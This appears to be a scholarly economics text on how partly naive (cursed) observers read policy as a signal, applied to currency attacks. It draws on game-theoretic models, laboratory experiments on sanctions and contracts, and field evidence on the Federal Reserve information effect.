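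A cursed observer never rules out any type, because his new belief in it is at least χ times his old one. He can also keep changing his belief when he hears the same news again, even though the repeat contains no new information. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, describe a broadcaster who always truthfully announces whether the state of the world is good or bad, and does so twice. Listeners initially think the two states equally likely. A rational listener is certain after one announcement. A listener with χ = 0.8 puts the chance of a good state at 60 per cent after hearing "good" once and 68 per cent after hearing it again. If investing would gain him 0.6 in a good state and lose him 1 in a bad one, the chance of a good state must be at least 62.5 per cent for him to invest, so he invests only after the second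 announcement.

Repeating a measure may therefore help with partly naive observers. When Bank Indonesia raised rates twice in eight days, the second rise could have reassured some investors even if they had known from the start that a determined bank would raise them twice.

### Inferring correctly from acts already seen

In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) assume nearly the opposite. Their players infer correctly from acts they have observed, and neglect only what they would learn from hypothetical, simultaneous or future acts. Cohen and Li illustrate the difference with a trading game from Eyster and Rabin that has three equally likely states. If Anna and Ben trade, Anna gains 3 in state one, gains 1 in state two and loses 3 in state three, and Ben's payoffs are the reverse. Anna knows only whether the state is three, and Ben knows only whether it is one.

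Suppose Ben knows the state is two or three. Anna will trade in state two but not in state three, so if a trade happens, Ben loses 1. When they decide simultaneously, a fully cursed Ben overlooks this. He thinks he is equally likely to lose 1 or gain 3 from a trade, so he agrees. If Anna instead decides first and Ben sees her accept, then in Cohen and Li's theory he realises that the state must be two and declines. Under the updating rule, he still thinks there is a χ/2 chance of state three, so he accepts if χ is above one-half. Eyster and Rabin had suspected that people are less cursed about acts they have seen, and Cohen and Li designed their theory to fit experiments that suggest the same.

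Observers see the policy that a central bank announces. The updating rule therefore predicts that partly cursed observers infer too little from it, while Cohen and Li's theory predicts that they infer as much as sophisticated observers do, however cursed they are. Under Cohen and Li's theory, observers might still neglect how the policymaker's later decision to keep or abandon the regime depends on θ. But this should matter little in the attack game, because an attacker's payoff depends only on whether the regime falls, and he can estimate that chance correctly without knowing which policymakers would abandon it.

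A secret defence of the peg is different because traders have to imagine it. In Cohen and Li's theory, traders can overlook the link between the defender's information and his decision to step in. Fong and colleagues' original theory does not cover secret acts, because it assumes that players see everything the others have done.

Cohen and Li's assumption may also apply to the policymaker, who has to imagine how observers would react to a measure she has not yet taken. In a signalling game that Fong and colleagues analyse, a sender gets 1 from message B and would get 2 from message A, because the receiver would respond to A differently. But a cursed sender partly believes that the receiver would respond to both messages in the same way, in which case she would get −1 from A. If her cursedness is at least one-third, she may therefore keep sending B. Similarly, a central banker might leave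 interest rates alone because she thinks speculators would attack just as much if she changed them.

Fong and colleagues also found that this result disappears if the receiver's possible answers to A and B have different names, even though nothing else about the game has changed. This is awkward because a prediction about a central banker should not depend on what economists call the speculators' options. In their unfinished *Notes on Inferential Naivety in Games*, Eyster and Rabin (2007) describe a similar sender more directly, calling her "guileless" if she acts as though nobody will infer anything from what she does.

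### A threat that the other side misjudges

The two theories also make different predictions in Fong and colleagues' main comparison, a game about an international crisis. A country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. It can threaten a rival or do nothing. The rival responds to a threat by conceding or escalating, and if the rival escalates, the country either fights or backs down.

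| Outcome | Country's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, rival concedes | 1 | −1 |
| Rival escalates, country backs down | −1 | 1 |
| War with a strong country | 2 | −2 |
| War with a weak country | −2 | 2 |

A strong country always threatens and is always willing to fight, while a weak one never fights but may bluff. If the rival is rational, a weak country bluffs half the time, so a country that makes a threat is strong with probability two-thirds. The rival then loses 1 on average whether it escalates or concedes, and it escalates half the time.

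A fully cursed rival under the updating rule learns nothing from the threat. It thinks the country is as likely to be weak as strong, and that either type would fight half the time. It therefore expects escalation to be worth 0.5 on average and always escalates, so a weak country never bluffs. Every threat comes from a strong country, but the rival still escalates and loses 2 each time, when it could have lost 1 by conceding.

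A fully cursed rival in Cohen and Li's theory understands what the threat implies about the country's strength, but wrongly thinks strong and weak countries would be equally likely to fight. This mistake makes escalation look better to the rival than it is, so a weak country bluffs less often, about 19 per cent of the time. A country that makes a threat then has an 84 per cent chance of being strong, which is just enough to keep the rival undecided.

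| Rival | Weak country bluffs | Rival escalates | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Fully cursed, updating rule | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Fully cursed, Cohen and Li | 19% | 50% | 25% |

Only a strong country fights, so the chances of war follow from the other figures. Under the updating rule, as χ rises from 0 to about 0.454, weak countries bluff less and less, but the rival still escalates half the time. Above 0.454 the rival always escalates, and the chance of war abruptly doubles. A small difference in how well people infer can therefore have a large effect, at least if Fong and colleagues' version of cursedness is the right one.

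### Partly naive observers and a raised policy

The updating rule can also be applied to the active-policy equilibrium, in which policymakers of intermediate strength raise r to 0.8 and nobody then attacks. The calculations below are original and only illustrative. Fong and colleagues state their theory for finitely many types, whereas θ here can take any value. Under their theory, an observer would also underestimate how much other observers' attacks depend on their signals. The calculations omit this effect, so χ measures only how much the observer neglects what the policy reveals.

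Suppose signals are noisy (σ = 1), χ is 0.5, and an observer with a signal of −0.2 sees r rise to 0.8. If the others hold back, the regime will fall only if θ is below 0. The probability of this is 60 per cent based on his signal alone, and 0 if he infers correctly from the rise. With χ at 0.5, he averages the two and gets 30 per cent, far below the 80 per cent he would need to attack. An observer with an even lower signal might be certain of collapse before the rise, but afterwards he would put its probability at no more than χ. Nobody attacks, then, as long as χ is below r₁. Since r₁ is 0.8 here, observers can neglect up to four-fifths of what the rise reveals and still respond to it exactly as sophisticated observers do.

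If χ is above r₁, some observers attack. They behave as naive observers would if the cost of attacking were r₁/χ. With χ = 0.9 and r₁ = 0.8, for example, they respond as if r were about 0.89. The weakest policymaker who finds the rise worthwhile then has a θ of 0.14, compared with 0.045 when observers are sophisticated and 0.23 when they are naive.

Partly naive observers also draw conclusions when r stays at 0.5. With χ = 0.5, they attack if their signals are below 0.89. The cutoff is 0.955 for sophisticated observers and 0.5 for naive ones, so half-naive observers are almost as suspicious of inaction as sophisticated ones. A half-naive observer with a signal of 0.8 would put the chance of collapse at about 42 per cent on his signal alone, and would be certain of collapse if he correctly interpreted the policymaker's inaction. He averages the two and gets 71 per cent, so he attacks. If a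 policymaker with θ = 1.2 left r alone, 35 per cent of half-naive observers would attack, compared with 38 per cent of sophisticated observers and 15 per cent of naive ones.

Half-naive observers differ more from sophisticated ones in the inactive-policy equilibrium, which depends on observers taking an unexpected rise as bad news. An observer with a signal of 0.5 thinks collapse and survival equally likely. If he is sophisticated, a rise to 0.8 might convince him that the regime is sure to fall, but if χ is 0.5, it can raise his estimate of the chance of collapse to 75 per cent at most. That is too low for him to attack at r = 0.8, so he and others with similar signals stay at home.

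A rise to 0.8 will then save some policymakers with θ just below 0.5, so they will want to make it. If policymakers can choose only between 0.5 and 0.8, the inactive-policy equilibrium breaks down once χ is above about 0.43. If they can set any r below 1, it breaks down for any χ above 0, because even a slightly naive observer will not be sure enough of collapse to attack when r is very close to 1. Fong and colleagues found a similar result for signalling games in general. An equilibrium in which every sender acts alike may survive when receivers are rational but fail when they are cursed enough, because cursed receivers cannot form the extreme beliefs that would deter senders from deviating.

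With a choice between 0.5 and 0.8 and a χ between 0.43 and 0.8, only the active-policy equilibrium of the two exists. A policymaker with θ = 0.1 can save her regime by raising r. She would be sure to lose it with fully naive observers and might lose it with fully sophisticated ones. This advantage comes entirely from the updating rule. If Cohen and Li are right about acts that people have seen, both equilibria remain possible, as with sophisticated observers.

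### Audiences that mix naive and sophisticated observers

An average χ of 0.5 can mean that every observer makes half the inference they should, or that half the observers are naive and the rest are sophisticated. Cohen and Li mention the second interpretation of partial cursedness for their own theory. Eyster and Rabin let χ differ from person to person, since experienced people may be less cursed.

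Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001) shows how much the make-up of an audience can matter. His example is the Allies' deception before D-Day in 1944, when they pretended they would land at Calais but landed at Normandy. In his model, a surprise landing is worth 1.4 to the attacker at Calais and 1 at Normandy, and an expected landing is worth nothing. Some defenders believe whatever the attacker announces, some believe the opposite, and some are sophisticated. Most attackers are unsophisticated and go to Calais, so sophisticated defenders always guard Calais.

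If 60 per cent of defenders are believers and 20 per cent are sophisticated, a sophisticated attacker who announces Normandy and lands at Calais surprises only the believers and gets 0.84 on average. If he announces Calais and lands at Normandy, he also surprises the sophisticated defenders but gets only 0.80, so he attacks Calais. With 48 per cent believers and 36 per cent sophisticated defenders, he would get 0.67 at Calais and 0.84 at Normandy, so he attacks Normandy. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, they cancel out the gains from fooling people, and naive players do as well as sophisticated ones. Crawford's attacker loses nothing by lying about his intentions, while a policymaker who raises r gives something up to reveal something about θ, but both have to consider how many people of each kind they face.

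The next calculations, also original, mix naive and sophisticated observers in the active-policy equilibrium with r₁ = 0.8 and noisy signals. After a rise, the sophisticated observers stay at home, but the naive ones attack if their signals are low enough. If half the crowd is naive and knows that the other half will stay at home, the naive observers attack on signals below −0.5, compared with −0.4 in a fully naive crowd. A regime with θ = 0.3 faces an attack by 5 per cent of the whole mixed crowd, compared with 15 per cent if everyone were naive and none if everyone were half-naive.

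The table gives the collapse threshold for each of the two kinds of audience. Here, that threshold is the strength of the weakest policymaker who finds it worthwhile to raise r.

| Average χ | Everyone equally naive | Naive and sophisticated observers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

When everyone is half-naive, each observer weighs his own doubts about the regime against what he infers from the rise, and nobody is sure enough of collapse to attack. In a crowd that mixes naive and sophisticated observers, the naive ones rely on their doubts alone, and the sophisticated ones can shrink an attack by staying out but cannot prevent it. Each additional naive observer therefore weakens deterrence a little, but when all observers are equally naive, deterrence does not weaken until χ reaches 0.8.

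The inactive-policy equilibrium can also survive more naivety in a mixed crowd than in one where everyone is equally naive. If half the observers are sophisticated, they may all take an unexpected rise in r as proof of weakness and attack, and they can bring down any regime with θ below 0.5 on their own. The policymaker then has no reason to raise r. When the choice of r is between 0.5 and 0.8, the equilibrium can survive until about two-thirds of the crowd is naive, compared with a χ of 0.43 when everyone is equally naive.

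A policymaker therefore needs to know who is likely to attack her. Professional currency traders may have similar experience with central banks, while the depositors in a bank run may include finance professionals and people who have never thought about why a bank would limit withdrawals. She cannot learn which kind of group she faces from an experiment that reports only the average χ of its subjects.

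## Laboratory evidence: do people read a policy as a signal?

Experimenters can separate the direct effect of a penalty from its informational effect by giving two groups the same penalty and varying only who chose it. Naive people will behave alike in both groups because the penalty is the same. People who draw inferences may respond differently if they know that someone with inside knowledge chose it.

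Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011), in *Sanctions that Signal*, made this comparison with 243 people at the University of Siena. Two players in each group of three choose an effort level, a whole number from 110 to 170. Each receives 35 tokens plus the lower of the two numbers, minus 85 per cent of his own number. Choosing a higher number than his partner only lowers a player's own payoff, so each wants to match the number he expects the other to choose. This makes the game a coordination problem, like a currency attack.

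In some groups, a sanction in the second round takes half a token from a player for every unit his number is below 170.

| Own number | Partner's number | Tokens without the sanction | Tokens with the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 170 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| 170 | 110 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 110 or 170 | 51.5 | 21.5 |

Suppose a player thinks his partner will choose either 110 or 170. Without the sanction, he should choose 170 only if he is more than 85 per cent sure that his partner will, but with the sanction he needs to be only 35 per cent sure. The sanction is still mild, since two players who expect 110 from each other do best to choose 110.

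The third player receives a quarter of the lower number, so she wants both numbers to be high. Each group plays twice, but nobody knows during the first round that there will be a second, and the two players do not learn each other's first number before they choose again. The second round took one of three forms:

- For 45 people, nothing changed.
- For 51 people, the experimenter imposed the sanction on everyone.
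- For 147 people, the third player saw both first-round numbers and could then introduce the sanction, at a cost to herself of 4 tokens. She did so in 29 of the 49 groups.

The subjects knew that the imposed sanction did not depend on anyone's past effort. It therefore resembles a policy r that the policymaker fixed before learning θ, while the third player's sanction resembles one the policymaker chose after learning θ. In the experiment, the hidden fact is the partner's past effort rather than the strength of a regime.

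If third players sanction whenever at least one number is low, a subject who chose a high number can infer from a sanction that his partner chose a low one. A subject who chose a low number learns nothing about his partner from a sanction, because his own choice was enough to trigger it.

### Bad news for cooperative subjects

The average number in the first round was 145. Galbiati and colleagues left out 39 players who had chosen more than 165, because those players had almost no room to go higher. The researchers split the rest at the median, 135, and compared how much the two groups changed their numbers between rounds.

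Without a sanction, the average rose only slightly, from 133 to 137. The imposed sanction raised numbers significantly more. It also led people to expect higher numbers from their partners, although the evidence for this is weaker. These results fit the theory of the direct effect, in which people respond both to their own costs and to how they expect others to respond.

Subjects who had picked low numbers raised them about as much whether the sanction was imposed or chosen, and none lowered them. The signalling theory predicts this, but naive subjects would have done the same. So only the cooperative subjects, who had started between 135 and 165, can show whether people draw inferences from the sanction.

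Cooperative subjects responded much less to a chosen sanction than to an imposed one. If one cooperative subject is drawn at random from each condition, the chance that the one with the imposed sanction raised his number more is 66 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. (Without ties, that would be 83 out of 100 pairs.) For expectations about the partner, the difference was 39 points, which is only marginally significant.

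The working paper concluded that a chosen sanction had no incentive effect on cooperative subjects. The published article, *Sanctions that signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2013), claims more cautiously that the negative signal "significantly reduces the effect of sanctions". The caution is justified because the groups of cooperative subjects had 9 to 21 observations each, too few to show that there was no effect.

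Resentment could also explain the result, if cooperative subjects wanted to punish the third player for introducing the sanction. Galbiati and colleagues looked for subjects who, after the third player chose the sanction, picked a number below the lowest they expected from their partner. Such a choice would hurt the third player without benefiting the subject. They found only 2 cases out of 58.

The lower first-round number averaged 135 in the groups that the third players sanctioned and 138 in the groups they left alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. A subject who had known this would have learned almost nothing from a sanction. The cooperative subjects were not naive, but they were not sophisticated observers either, because they did not know how the policy depended on the hidden fact. They seem to have assumed that the third players followed a sensible rule, when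 in fact they did not. Cursedness cannot describe this mistake, because χ measures only how far people infer too little.

With only 49 groups, Galbiati and colleagues could have missed a moderate link between low effort and sanctions. The subjects also played only once, so they could not learn how third players behaved.

### Sanctions as a sign of many egoists

Van der Weele, one of the experimenters, had already proposed a theory of sanctions as signals in *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (2007). The paper considers a population of egoists and "conditional cooperators", who cooperate if they expect others to do so. Only the government knows how many people of each type there are.

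Suppose that conditional cooperators pay their taxes willingly if they expect at least half of other taxpayers to pay, and that they currently expect 60 per cent to pay. The government then announces a heavy penalty for evasion. If the cooperators conclude that the government must have found many egoists, and lower their estimate to 40 per cent, they will stop paying willingly. The penalty now has to be heavy enough to make them pay, as well as the egoists. The government might have done better with a light penalty that left their trust intact, and van der Weele suggests this as a reason why real penalties for tax evasion are low. *The Signaling Power of Sanctions in Social Dilemmas* (van der Weele, 2012), a later version of the paper, also finds that norms among conditional cooperators allow lower sanctions than a population made up entirely of egoists would need.

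People in this theory have different preferences, but the experiment paid all players the same way, so they could differ only in their beliefs. A chosen sanction still discouraged the cooperative players, so the signal does not seem to require real egoists in the population.

A harsh policy is bad news in van der Weele's theory but good news in the active-policy equilibrium of the attack game, because different policymakers have a use for it. A government facing more egoists has more to gain from sanctions, just as a third player in Siena had more to gain when her group's numbers were low. In the attack game, a policymaker who is certain to fall gains nothing by raising r, so observers who see a rise can rule her out. The Siena results are therefore evidence that people ask why somebody chose a policy, but they do not imply that speculators would take a rise in interest rates as bad news.

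### Employers who have seen how others work

The two sanctions compared in Siena differed in more than information. A person chose one and the experimenter imposed the other, and people may simply react differently to a decision by another person. In *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, Danilov and Sliwka (2013) avoided this problem with experiments at the University of Cologne in which a person always made the choice and only that person's knowledge varied.

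An employer offers a worker either a fixed wage of €5 or a bonus of €5 that she pays only if a project succeeds. The worker chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success, and the employer earns €12 if the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker money, so a selfish worker chooses 0 under the fixed wage and 30 under the bonus. In one condition, the employer knows nothing about other workers. In the other, she has seen the efforts of ten workers from an earlier session, and her worker knows she has seen them but does not see them himself.

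Danilov and Sliwka then ran the same experiment again, except that the employer had to pay €2 to use the bonus. The table shows average effort in both experiments.

| Contract | Uninformed employer | Informed employer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, bonus free to use | 35 | 53 |
| Bonus, free to use | 43 | 49 |
| Fixed wage, bonus costs €2 | 29 | 42 |
| Bonus, costs €2 | 47 | 35 |

Workers put in about 50 per cent more effort for a fixed wage if an informed employer, who knew how others behave, had chosen it. Such an employer had presumably seen people work hard without a bonus. An informed employer's choice of a bonus made no significant difference to effort when the bonus was free to use. When it cost €2, effort under the bonus fell by a quarter, presumably because workers thought that only an employer who had seen a lot of shirking would pay for it.

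The effect of the employer's cost therefore matches signalling theory. Workers faced the same payoffs in both experiments, but a bonus that cost the employer more gave them stronger evidence of what she had seen. The statistical support is moderate. Each average comes from 28 or 30 workers, and the significant differences have p-values between 0.017 and 0.045 in one-sided tests.

Danilov and Sliwka also measured inferences directly by asking a new group of people online to guess what an informed employer had seen before she chose between a bonus and a fixed wage. People who knew she had chosen the bonus guessed an average effort of 49 under the fixed wage, while those who knew she had chosen the fixed wage guessed 62. Naive people would have given the same answer in both cases.

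Under the fixed wage, one worker in five made almost no effort, whether or not the employer was informed. But a third of workers with uninformed employers made a small effort, between 3 and 34, and none of those with informed employers did. The workers who made almost no effort may have understood the signal and ignored it, since their pay did not depend on how hard others worked. Speculators in a currency attack would have to heed such a signal, because they lose money if they misjudge what other speculators will do.

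### Inferring motives

A policy may also reveal the motives of the person who chose it, even if that person has no inside knowledge. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, tested this online with 883 people in Britain. A player chooses between a project that pays everyone in a group of three £8 and one that pays him and one other person £12 but the third only £6. Before he decides, another player can add a £2 fee to the unequal project, charged to each of the two people who gain from it. The first player would still earn £10 from that project, so the fee alone should not change his mind if he is selfish.

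In one condition, the unequal project leaves out the player who sets the fee, so she may be protecting her own income. In the other, the project leaves out a bystander, and the player who sets the fee would have to pay it too.

| Who would lose from the unequal project | Choose the equal project without a fee | Choose it with a fee | Choose it only without a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player who sets the fee | 47% | 48% | 13% |
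| A bystander | 39% | 55% | 4% |

The fee raised the share of fair choices only when it protected somebody else. When it protected the person who set it, it made about as many people behave worse as better. Nosenzo and colleagues asked other participants to predict these choices, and their predictions followed the same pattern. The published version, *The motive matters* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2024), adds that the fee carries a somewhat weaker moral message when it costs the punisher less.

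A government that punishes protest to keep itself in power resembles the player who protects her own income. Citizens may resent its measures as self-serving, whatever they infer about the government's strength. The theory of attacks leaves out this resentment because, in that theory, observers care only about money and the chance of success.

People can also take a sanction as a sign that others will cooperate. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* (Feld and Tyran, 2005) reports an experiment on contributions to a common fund, in which a mild penalty did not secure compliance if the experimenters imposed it. Compliance was much better if the group had voted for the same penalty, because the vote led people to expect cooperation. In Siena, an outsider chose the sanction after seeing what people had done. People in both experiments considered where the sanction had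 come from, so they drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Acts that people see and acts they have to imagine

The two theories of cursedness disagree about whether people infer too little from an act they have already seen. Cohen and Li say people do not, relying partly on a voting experiment that Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa published in 2014. A small jury illustrates the problem subjects face in such experiments. Suppose two jurors always vote to convict a guilty defendant but sometimes vote to convict an innocent one. A third juror's vote matters only if these two disagree, and they can disagree only if the defendant is innocent. The third juror should therefore vote to acquit, even if he privately leans towards guilt.

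According to Cohen and Li, people tend to miss this kind of reasoning when everyone votes at the same time, but vote sensibly once they can see how others have voted. Similarly, bidders who can watch their rivals during an auction suffer less from the winner's curse than bidders who submit sealed bids.

Cohen and Li also reanalysed three experiments on hypothetical thinking. Their theory correctly predicts how behaviour changed when the experimenters altered what subjects could see, but full rationality and Eyster and Rabin's original theory do not. The updating rule of Fong, Lin and Palfrey predicts no change in two of the experiments and does not cover the third. These results favour Cohen and Li's view that people infer well from what they have seen, although they designed their theory with such experiments in mind.

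The Cologne experiment suggests that people can sometimes do better than this theory predicts. Workers stated an effort for each contract before they knew which one their employer had chosen, and they still drew an inference from the imagined choice. However, asking separately about each contract may have prompted them to think about why an employer would choose it.

Older signalling experiments offer another way to compare the theories. *Supplemental Appendix of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2025) derives the updating rule's predictions for two games from Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt's 1993 study. In each game, the sender is one of two equally likely types and sends one of two messages, and the receiver chooses among three responses. If receivers are rational, both types send the same message in every equilibrium of either game. If χ is at least 4/7, the first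 game also has an equilibrium in which the two types send different messages, and above 2/3 this is the only equilibrium. The second game has no such equilibrium at any χ. Senders who reveal their type in the first game but not in the second would therefore suggest that receivers are very cursed.

Fong and colleagues did the same for a deterrence game from an experiment that Jung and others reported in 1994. A monopolist faces eight possible competitors, one after another. There is a one-third chance that the monopolist is strong and prefers to fight anyone who enters its market. Otherwise it is weak and would rather give way, but it may fight early competitors to appear strong.

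Their formula implies that rational competitors stay out for the first four periods and begin to enter in the fifth. If χ is 0.5, competitors begin to enter in the second period. If χ is 1, they enter from the start, and a weak monopolist never fights because fighting would not change their minds. Naive competitors are therefore harder to deter in this game. The period in which people first enter is some evidence of how much they infer, which an average of all their choices might conceal.

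### Inferring something from inaction

In an active-policy equilibrium, observers should also draw conclusions when the policymaker leaves r at r₀. The laboratory evidence suggests that people find this harder than drawing conclusions from an action.

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied inferences from silence in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver tries to guess the number, but the sender earns more if the guess is high. A sender with a 5 should therefore reveal it. Silence then means 4 or less, so a sender with a 4 should reveal it too, and so on down the scale until only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated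 feedback.

Another of Danilov and Sliwka's experiments shows a similar difference between action and inaction. One player decided how many of his 120 points to give to a second player, who could first require him to give at least 10. When the second player imposed the minimum after seeing how others had behaved, gifts fell from 22 points to 16, although the evidence for this drop is weak. When she left him free after seeing the same information, gifts did not rise. Danilov and Sliwka suggest that this is because leaving people free was common in this game, so the first player learned little from it.

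The Siena experiment provides weak evidence of the same thing. A cooperative subject who saw the third player decline to introduce a sanction could have concluded that his partner had cooperated too, and so become more certain of what his partner would do next. But in the 20 groups without a chosen sanction, subjects on the whole became no more certain about their partners.

If speculators behave like these subjects, they will react more reliably to a rise in r than to the lack of one. In the active-policy equilibrium with noisy signals (σ = 1), a policymaker who leaves r alone would then face a smaller attack than the theory predicts for sophisticated observers. If signals are precise (σ = 0.25), her inaction may reassure speculators less than it should. The updating rule does not predict this difference between action and inaction, because it applies the same χ to both.

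### From these games to a currency attack

On the whole, subjects were closer to sophisticated than to naive when they saw a measure chosen by somebody with inside knowledge. This result was fairly consistent across efforts and beliefs, and across games with different incentives. Subjects were closer to naive about silence and about acts they had to imagine. These findings are averages, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether most people infer moderately well or some infer fully and others not at all. The difference matters in the attack game, where a mixed crowd is harder to deter than one whose members are all equally naive.

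None of the experiments here tests the attack game itself, because the crowd cannot overthrow the policymaker in any of them. The hidden information in Siena and Cologne is also about how other people behave, not about the policymaker's strength. Subjects who can work out that a sanction means low effort may not work out that a rise in r means the policymaker expects to survive, since they would have to consider what she expects all the other observers to do. The experiments also cannot show whether a real crowd would play the inactive-policy or the active-policy equilibrium, because sophisticated observers could play either.

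Experience probably changes how people read a policy, but it does not necessarily make them read more into it. Receivers in the silence experiment rightly became more suspicious with feedback. Subjects in Siena might have become less suspicious if repeated play had shown them that third players introduced sanctions with little regard for past effort. In both cases, people would have moved towards the true relationship between the policy and the hidden fact. Speculators get few chances to learn this relationship for any one central bank, because currency crises are rare and governors change.

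The stakes were also small. People in Siena earned about €7.50 for 35 minutes, and those in Cologne, who were mostly students, earned about €10 for an hour. The British participants earned £2.60 on average, and only one in twenty received any money from the game itself. A currency trader with millions at risk has more reason to think carefully about a central bank's motives and can pay economists to help. This should reduce errors from not thinking, such as accepting silence at face value. It would do less to prevent the error in Siena, where people thought about the policymaker's motives but misjudged how she made decisions.

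## Field evidence: central banks, currency defences and repression

Field researchers look for reactions among currency traders or citizens that naive observers would not have, and then try to rule out other explanations for them. They lack the direct comparison available in the laboratory, where half the participants can face a policy that an insider chose and the other half the same policy chosen at random.

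### A surprise rate rise as good news

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary monetary policy, where there is no regime to attack. The policy committee of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), announces interest-rate decisions at eight scheduled meetings a year. Here the hidden fact θ is the state of the economy. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so a naive forecaster who sees a surprise rise should lower his forecast of economic growth. A sophisticated forecaster also asks why the Fed raised rates. If he thinks it has noticed a strength in the economy that he missed, he may raise his forecast instead.

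In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, a 2013 working paper revised in 2018, Nakamura and Steinsson found that forecasts do go up. They measured each surprise by the change in interest-rate futures during the 30 minutes around the Fed's announcement. Futures prices reflect where traders expect interest rates to go, so at the start of that window they should already include all public information. The forecasts came from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasting teams.

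Between 1995 and 2014, a surprise rise of one percentage point in interest rates went with an increase of about one point in forecast growth, with a standard error of 0.32. Actual surprises were much smaller, typically about 0.05 of a point, so forecasts usually changed very little. Nakamura and Steinsson also fitted a model to the reactions of forecasts and bond prices. They estimate that about two-thirds of the change in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates after an announcement comes from new beliefs about how high a rate the economy can bear, and the other third from a tightening of policy in the usual sense.

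Forecasters can learn from the Fed only if it knows something they don't. It sees almost the same data as everyone else, but it employs a large staff of economists to interpret them. Nakamura and Steinsson compare the Fed's influence to a stock analyst's. When an analyst at Merrill Lynch downgraded the mortgage lender Countrywide in August 2007, its shares fell by 13 per cent in a day, although he too was mostly interpreting public information. Nakamura and Steinsson found that surprise interest-rate rises tended to come when the Fed's internal growth forecasts were higher than the Blue Chip forecasts, and that the gap tended to narrow afterwards.

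### When the bank and the forecasters react to the same news

The weak point is that the interest-rate surprise is measured over 30 minutes but the change in forecasts over a month. Nakamura and Steinsson acknowledge that they have to assume the surprise was unrelated to anything else that affected forecasts in that month.

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, reject this assumption. Blue Chip forecasters answer the survey in the first days of the month. Suppose a strong employment report comes out on the Friday after they answer, and two weeks later the Fed raises rates by more than traders expected. In the next survey, the forecasters raise their growth forecasts because of the employment report. It looks as if they learned something from the Fed, but they and the Fed both reacted to the same report.

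This explanation also requires traders to underestimate how strongly the Fed reacts to such reports, since otherwise the rise would not surprise them. Bauer and Swanson cite several studies suggesting that traders did. They also point out that four of the eight announcements that most influenced Nakamura and Steinsson's result came when the economy was plainly weakening, in 2001, 2007 and 2008, and the other four when it was plainly strengthening, between 1999 and 2004.

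Bauer and Swanson then repeated the analysis for 217 announcements between 1990 and 2019, accounting for the economic news released before each one, and the result changed sign. A surprise rise of one point now went with a fall of about 0.6 points in forecast growth and an increase of about 0.3 points in forecast unemployment, as the direct effect predicts. They note that the Fed may still reveal some information, but too little to outweigh the usual effect of higher rates.

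In July 2019 they also wrote to the chief economists of all 52 forecasting firms in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. If the Fed's rate turned out higher than expected, 18 would lower their growth forecasts, 13 would leave them unchanged, and 5 said it would depend on other factors. None said they would simply raise them. One of the five said he would ask himself, "Does the Fed know something?"

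The other answers may not be naive, although they look it, because several of the forecasters said that the Fed knows no more than they do. Bauer and Swanson found that the Fed's internal forecasts had been almost exactly as accurate as the Blue Chip ones. A forecaster who has considered what the Fed might know and decided that it knows nothing new will behave like one who never considered it. Forecasters may also overrate their own work, as Bauer and Swanson acknowledge, and so underreport how much they take from the Fed.

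Under their explanation, traders may still learn about the Fed, rather than the economy, from a surprise rate rise. If they have underestimated how strongly the Fed reacts to news, they can infer that it is more determined than they thought. *Fed Communications and Inflation Expectations* (2026), an Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, offers some support for this. It reports that investors expect lower inflation after a surprise tightening, especially at longer horizons. If they had concluded that the Fed saw inflation coming, they would have expected higher inflation. A single decision is also unlikely to change inflation many years ahead through borrowing costs alone, so investors may be learning about the Fed's resolve.

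### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *Decomposing Monetary Policy Surprises*, Ricco and Savini (2025) doubt that traders could have misjudged the Fed in the way Bauer and Swanson suggest. Random errors would cancel out, so Bauer and Swanson's explanation requires traders to have kept making the same mistake. Bauer and Swanson answer that the Fed became more responsive over time and traders were slow to notice. But researchers have found similar patterns for central banks in the euro area, Britain, Japan and South Africa. Traders would have had to underestimate how strongly all of these banks respond, including the European Central Bank, which critics more often accuse of reacting too little. When Ricco and Savini estimated the two effects separately, differences in information explained most of the puzzling results and misjudgements about the Fed's behaviour almost none.

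Jarociński and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, also allowed that both explanations could be partly right. They relied in part on share prices, which normally fall when interest rates rise unexpectedly. If the two rise together, investors have probably taken the decision as good news about the economy. Jarociński and Karadi found clear signs of such information effects. Traders' misjudgements of the Fed mattered from day to day but had little effect on monthly data.

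Bauer and Swanson had shown that older public news partly predicts how interest-rate futures move when the Fed makes an announcement. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026), in *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak*, found that such news also predicts how futures move when the government publishes inflation or employment figures. They found no such pattern at randomly chosen times on the same days. Since the Fed does nothing when these figures come out, what traders learn about its behaviour can be at most part of the explanation for this predictability.

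Miranda-Agrippino and Williams argue that traders react to a Fed announcement much as they do to new data because they find economic news in both. That is plausible, but the pattern does not show that the Fed knows more than traders do, since it also appears when the Fed is silent. Traders may not fully absorb old news until some event makes them think about it.

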